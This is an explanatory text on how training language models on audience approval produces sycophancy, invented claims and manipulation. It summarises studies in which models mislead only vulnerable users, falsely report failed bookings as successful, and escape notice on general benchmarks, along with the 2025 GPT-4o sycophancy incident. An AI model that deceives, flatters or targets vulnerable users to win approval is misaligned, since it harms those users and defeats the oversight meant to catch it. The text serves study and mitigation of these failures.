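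Even a label that is usually accurate does harm when it is applied to the wrong person. Suppose the hospital's model guesses from the wording of a question whether the reader is a patient or a nurse, and is right 90% of the time for both groups. With a small β, each group would get its preferred answer 74% of the time. When everyone received the plain answer, nurses got their preferred answer 20% of the time and patients 80%, so nurses would be much better off and patients worse off.

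Guessing works even worse when one group is rare. If 980 of every 1,000 visitors to the hospital's website are patients and 20 are nurses, the same model would label 98 patients and 18 nurses as nurses. More than four-fifths of the readers who got the nurses' version would be patients. The hospital would do better to give everyone the plain answer and offer a button for the technical one.

### Profiling and echo chambers

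A label can also reveal private information. Kumar and colleagues warn that a model which associates preferences with particular communities could expose their members' beliefs and interests. A model may also retain what it learned from comments that people have since deleted. In a hospital, a label such as "newly diagnosed" or "intellectual disability" is itself health information, and it could appear in logs that many employees can read.

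The people who would benefit most from tailored explanations may also be the easiest to exploit. Zhao and colleagues note that someone could use a model adapted to a group to persuade that group's members to act unethically, and Wang and colleagues describe misinformation aimed at a person's weaknesses. A company that identifies anxious patients to reassure them could also use that information to sell them something.

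People seem to care how a system learns about them. PRISM-X participants rated the acceptability of different ways of personalising a model on a 100-point scale. Methods based on preferences they had deliberately given averaged 74, while methods that inferred preferences without asking averaged 53. Physiological signals and psychological traits were among the least acceptable, and chat history fell in between. A hospital can ask patients which kind of explanation they want and store only "plain" or "technical", because the model doesn't need the reason for their choice.

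The largest human-rated gain for ComPO that Kumar and colleagues highlight was for r/Conservative. They suggest that community labels can help groups whose views ordinary models represent poorly, but that the same training could reinforce echo chambers. A model that has learned what one community upvotes may leave out facts and arguments the community dislikes. It may also serve members who disagree with the majority poorly, because training still pools the preferences of everyone under the same label.

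For this reason, Singh and colleagues kept their experiments mainly to recommendations and avoided questions about values. Wang and colleagues suggest that models may need to behave consistently for everyone when they give factual information or are used in safety-critical settings.

### Setting bounds on tailoring

Kumar and colleagues refer readers to a 2024 paper by Kirk and colleagues on the benefits, risks and bounds of personalisation. Their proposal that the wider community should set limits on tailoring leaves open who speaks for that community. This question matters much more for answers about politics than for answers about blood tests. At a hospital, the clinicians responsible for its leaflets could decide which facts every answer must contain.

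Wang and colleagues recommend letting readers see and change the group the system has put them in, and letting them opt out of personalisation. They also recommend measuring quality separately for each group, because a group with little data may get worse answers even when it has its own label.

With a labelled model, a developer can test the limits fairly easily by asking the same question under every label and comparing the answers. For the HbA1c question, a nurse could check that the patient, nurse and unlabelled versions all state that 7.8% is in the diabetic range. The patient version is the most likely to fail, because patients rarely chose the answer that mentioned the diagnostic threshold.

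## When the training target is the audience's approval

In the HbA1c example, 80% of patients preferred response A, which never mentions that 7.8% is in the diabetic range. Their choices record only their approval while reading, when readers often can't judge whether an answer is true or will leave them better off. Patients can tell at once that an explanation is kind, but they may not learn that it misled them until weeks later, when a doctor starts treatment. By then the developer has already trained on their choice.

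Suppose 5% of a model's draft answers contain an invented reassurance, such as a claim that most people's readings return to normal within three months. Patients can't check the claim, and 70% of the time they prefer an answer with it to one without it. If the developer has the model write two drafts per question and trains it to imitate the one patients prefer, 6.9% of the training examples will contain the claim. RLHF's optimal policy would include it 10.9% of the time at β = 1 and 99.6% of the time at β = 0.1. If patients could recognise the claim as false and preferred the answer without it 70% of the time, the optimal policy would include it 2.2% of the time at β = 1.

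In reward over-optimisation, the reward model wrongly gives a high score to an answer like C, which patients dislike. Here the reward model correctly predicts what patients like, so a more accurate one wouldn't help. More raters wouldn't help either, unless some of them could check the claim.

### Competing for simulated customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) measured what happens when models are trained to win over an audience. A model wrote a sales pitch from an Amazon product description, a campaign statement from a candidate's biography, or a social media post from a news article. They instructed it to be persuasive and stay faithful to the source. The model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated customers, voters or social media users commented on both and picked one. GPT-4o-mini played all 20 from short character descriptions, some of them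 of film characters.

El and Zou trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, in two ways. The first trains the model to imitate the version most of the audience preferred. The second, text feedback, does the same and also trains the model to predict the audience's comments. Neither is DPO or standard RLHF, because neither uses a reward model or trains the model to make the losing version less likely.

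On new products, candidates and articles, the audience preferred the tuned models' messages to the untuned models' messages 50.1% to 57.5% of the time. Qwen had both the smallest gain, in sales, and the largest, on social media. GPT-4o then checked each message for several kinds of harm, and the table gives the percentage it flagged.

| Harm | Model | Before training | After imitation | After text feedback |
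|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: numbers not in the source | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populist language | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Social media: numbers not in the source | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
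| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

El and Zou call numbers that aren't in the source "disinformation", although a correct figure from the model's memory would also count. Some of their examples are clearly false. One article reported that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, but Qwen or Llama, tuned with text feedback, put the toll at 80. A tuned model also described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

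Most of the rates rose, but the absolute changes are often small. Qwen's sales misrepresentation rate rose 57%, from 0.91% to 1.43%, but with 1,024 products that means about 15 flagged pitches instead of 9. The increase for Qwen's social media posts is more convincing, from about 17 flagged posts to 49. But Llama's posts contained fewer unsupported numbers after training, even though the audience liked them better.

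In their abstract, El and Zou report a 4.9% gain in votes alongside a 22.3% rise in disinformation. The gain comes from Llama with text feedback and the rise from Qwen with imitation, so no single model produced both figures. They also call the results emergent misalignment, but the harms appear in the task the model trained on, not in unrelated ones.

### How far to trust a simulated audience

A simulated audience could exaggerate the problem. GPT-4o-mini spends no money and never receives the product, so an invented feature has no consequences for it. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalize made-up claims. They add that a simulated audience may prefer text that resembles its own.

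The results depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The tuned models won by similar or larger margins. Populist language increased in every case, and sales misrepresentation also increased. But unsupported numbers in campaign statements did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

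The repeat also shows roughly how much the rates vary by chance. The untuned models' instructions did not depend on which group of simulated people would judge the messages, so their rates should have been about the same both times. Before training, Llama's rate of populist language was 23.0% in one experiment and 20.9% in the other, a gap larger than the increase from training in the first experiment. The evidence that training increases populist language is still fairly good, because the rate rose for both models with both methods and both audiences, but the size of any one increase is not reliable.

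El and Zou also showed people pairs of sales pitches for 49 products, one from the untuned Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback. In 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), people said the tuned model's pitch would make them more likely to buy. This is close to the simulated audience's 55.9%, but the 925 choices came from only 38 people, so they aren't fully independent.

The check supports the claim that approval gained in simulation carries over to people, but it provides almost no evidence about whether deception makes a pitch more appealing. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 tuned pitches would have contained misrepresentation, so people must have preferred the others for different reasons.

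### Misleading only the people who reward it

Audiences also include people who are easier to mislead than the rest. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and applied repeated rounds of KTO, a method that learns from ratings of single responses.

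In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drugs or violence. Most rewarded sound advice, but some rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the descriptions didn't say that the users were gullible.

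A model maximises approval by giving each group what it rewards, so a developer who looks at average ratings will see only an improvement. Williams and colleagues also ran public benchmarks for sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy) and toxic language. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original.

The experiment shows that the training method will find people who reward such advice if they exist. It can't show how many real people would, because Williams and colleagues built the vulnerability into the simulation. The result was the same with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

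Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. Tailoring removes some of that protection. If a hospital adds a label such as "newly diagnosed and anxious", and anxious patients reward false comfort, the model can learn to give it whenever the label appears, without having to infer which patients are anxious.

### Thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT

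Real users' ratings contributed to a failure in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions within days and then restored the previous version.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this change, combined with others, weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the problem worse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

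Before the release, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the users' response. Measuring whether users like a model is a poor way to check it for problems when it was trained to be liked.

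OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward. Its account is good evidence that user ratings can hide the problem, but weaker evidence about how much they caused it.

User ratings of another chatbot, Anthropic's Claude, suggest that users reward some harmful conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their values. For instance, Claude affirmed some users' persecution theories and wrote complete romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word.

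Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when users had acted on the distorted judgements or plans. Some of these users regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

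### Training for persuasion

A campaign tuning a model for its party's supporters might care more about whether an answer changes readers' minds than about whether they like it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured changes in opinion among 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after discussing the issue with a model that was trying to persuade them.

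The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far a reply would shift the person's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest, so the chatbot's weights didn't change. With open Llama models, this method raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. It raised the persuasive effect of an 8-billion-parameter Llama from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

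Conversations were more persuasive when they contained more factual claims, and the methods that added claims also tended to make them less accurate. The inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a 405-billion-parameter Llama to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of adding claims, which participants had little chance to check in a conversation of about nine minutes.

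Imitation had a different effect here than in El and Zou's experiments. SFT on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made the Llama models' claims 4.9 points more accurate but hardly more persuasive. Accuracy may have improved because the conversations involved many models, including much stronger ones, whereas El and Zou's models imitated only their own winning messages.

Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point in every test, so for a political campaign the reward mattered more than detailed knowledge of the reader. The reward model helped less with leading commercial models, adding about 0.6 points on average, possibly because their candidate replies varied less.

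### How agreement enters the training data

Recent studies have traced sycophancy to particular features of the preference pairs. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, such as "7.8% is normal, isn't it?" They show that light training makes a model agree more often if, among the answers it already writes, those that agree with the user score higher on average than those that correct the user. With stronger training, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can be enough to increase agreement.

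To see how often this happens, Shapira and colleagues took many factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 responses to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models scored agreement higher on about 30–40% of the prompts. As the number of candidate responses grew, choosing the best-scoring one produced more agreement on those prompts and less on the rest. Optimisation therefore doesn't always make a model more sycophantic, and a developer can check before training whether the reward model favours agreement.

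Under the Bradley–Terry model, whether agreement or correction scores higher depends on the average log-odds across pairs that contrast the two, not on how many of those pairs agreement wins. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time in nine such pairs but only 1% of the time in a tenth. Its log-odds are 0.41 in each of the nine and −4.6 in the tenth, which average about −0.09, so correction scores slightly higher. Pairs in which almost everyone rejects the false answer therefore have a large influence, and a hospital could deliberately include some.

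Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but haven't tested, that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own questions, because these raters share the misconception in the prompt. If so, collecting choices from the audience during ordinary use would make sycophancy worse, though it is otherwise an attractive method for tailoring.

But sycophancy can also arise when no rater rewards it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, an openly documented model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then challenged its answers with replies such as "Are you sure?" It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards.

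The preference pairs contained no obvious examples of this. The preferred responses agreed with the user's view 5.9% of the time and the rejected ones 6.4%. But in about half of the data, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters wrote every preferred response and one with 0.6 billion wrote every rejected response, following Geng and colleagues' method of learning from the difference in quality between paired responses. The larger model was also 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to give in when challenged.

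Training on that half alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses cut it to 0.6%. Across 15 more models trained on other pairs of writers, the ratio between the two writers' rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the result. Six other preference tuning methods had effects at least as large as DPO's, while SFT on the preferred responses raised the rate less than half as much.

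A hospital that builds its pairs from a strong and a weak model could therefore teach its own model to back down when a patient insists that 7.8% is normal, even if every preferred explanation is accurate. Blank and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and only on multiple-choice questions, so larger models may behave differently in longer conversations.

### Putting fact checks in the reward

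The most direct countermeasure is to lower the score of answers that contain false claims or leave out essential facts. For example, a hospital could give a low score to any answer that doesn't say an HbA1c of 7.8% is in the diabetic range, however much patients like the answer. Patients' preferences would then matter only for choosing among acceptable answers.

A model can learn to exploit an imperfect checker. In the opening example, the invented reassurance raised an answer's score by 0.85. If the checker catches half of all invented claims and subtracts 2 for each one it catches, inventing a claim lowers the score by 0.15 on average. But the kinds of claim the checker never catches still raise the score by the full 0.85, and the model can learn to use only those.

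Williams and colleagues similarly found that a ticket-booking chatbot learned to tell users their booking had succeeded when the booking system had returned an error they couldn't see. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Filtering reduced harm in several settings, but no version of it worked best in every setting.

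To limit sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty for agreeing with false beliefs that stops training from increasing that agreement. If every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one, the penalty is 0.5. They didn't train a model with it, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several answers. The method must reliably detect agreement and recognise which users are mistaken. That is feasible for blood test thresholds but much harder for politics.

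Automated fact-checking is good enough to be useful. In the persuasion study, accuracy ratings from a version of GPT-4o with web search correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. But Hackenburg and colleagues used this checker only to measure accuracy, and a checker that works well on ordinary text may do worse on text from a model trained against it.

### Asking again after the consequences

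Kazeev and Phan argue in *Position* that advice should be judged by its results rather than by how satisfied people are when they receive it. A business plan would be judged by whether the business survived, and a clinical recommendation by the patient's health. A hospital could ask patients to rate an explanation again after their next appointment, when they know what the doctor said. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI likewise planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

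Claude users gave lower ratings after acting on distorted judgements, which suggests that later opinions contain different information. But this finding comes from observing people who chose to leave a rating, not from training a model on delayed judgements. Delayed ratings are also slower to collect and harder to connect to a particular answer, and someone who still believes a false claim has no reason to mark it down.

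Collecting ratings after a short delay may not be enough if the harm takes longer to appear. In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it had a pleasant experience at first. They gave higher ratings after that experience but before the harm appeared, so the model learned to play down the risks.

Training on results can also reward deception. A model trained only on health outcomes will learn to exaggerate a treatment's benefits if that makes more patients take it, so Kazeev and Phan rule out dishonesty even when it would benefit the user. A hospital that adopts delayed judgements would still need the fact check.

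### Adding honesty data

A developer can mix examples of honest behaviour into the training data. Williams and colleagues used the closest available substitute, two public safety datasets, which made up as much as 75% of the data in each round. The model still learned to encourage harmful plans in the therapy setting, but its scores on the public safety tests improved, which made the problem harder to notice.

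Those datasets didn't cover the situations in which the model was learning to mislead people, and examples closer to those situations might work better. For the hospital, these would be pairs in which a frightened patient asks for reassurance and the preferred answer is kind and accurate. The rejected answer should be equally kind but false, so that the model learns to avoid falsehood without learning to avoid kindness.

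Removing bad examples may achieve little when the signal is spread across the whole dataset. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the pairs most closely associated with sycophancy, with little effect. They recommend taking the preferred and rejected responses from models with similar levels of sycophancy, or drawing both from a large pool of models. In OLMo 3, the half of the data drawn from a varied pool increased sycophancy much less than the half written by a single pair of models.

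### Testing the readers most at risk

Average results can miss harm to a small group. If 2% of patients are likely to approve of answers that give false comfort, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including none of them. A hospital therefore has to look for these patients, who might include people with severe health anxiety or people who rely on the chatbot for company. It should involve clinicians and test the chatbot on prepared conversations before any patient sees its answers.

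The test questions should resemble those used in training, since the general tests in Williams and colleagues' experiments missed the targeted behaviour. The hospital can reuse the comparison of answers under different audience labels, but change only what the user reveals about themselves.

Tests for sycophancy should also vary the user's stated belief. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends asking factual questions with different user opinions attached, and measuring agreement and correctness separately. A model that always contradicts the user would score well on a test that measured only agreement. A polite answer that acknowledges the user's worry isn't sycophantic if it also corrects the user's mistake.

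Some conversations should include pushback from the user after the first answer. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) distinguish changing an answer because the user has offered a reason from changing it because the user is displeased. A patient who mentions a recent blood transfusion gives the model a good reason to reconsider an HbA1c result, since transfusions can distort the test, but a patient who only repeats that the result must be normal does not.
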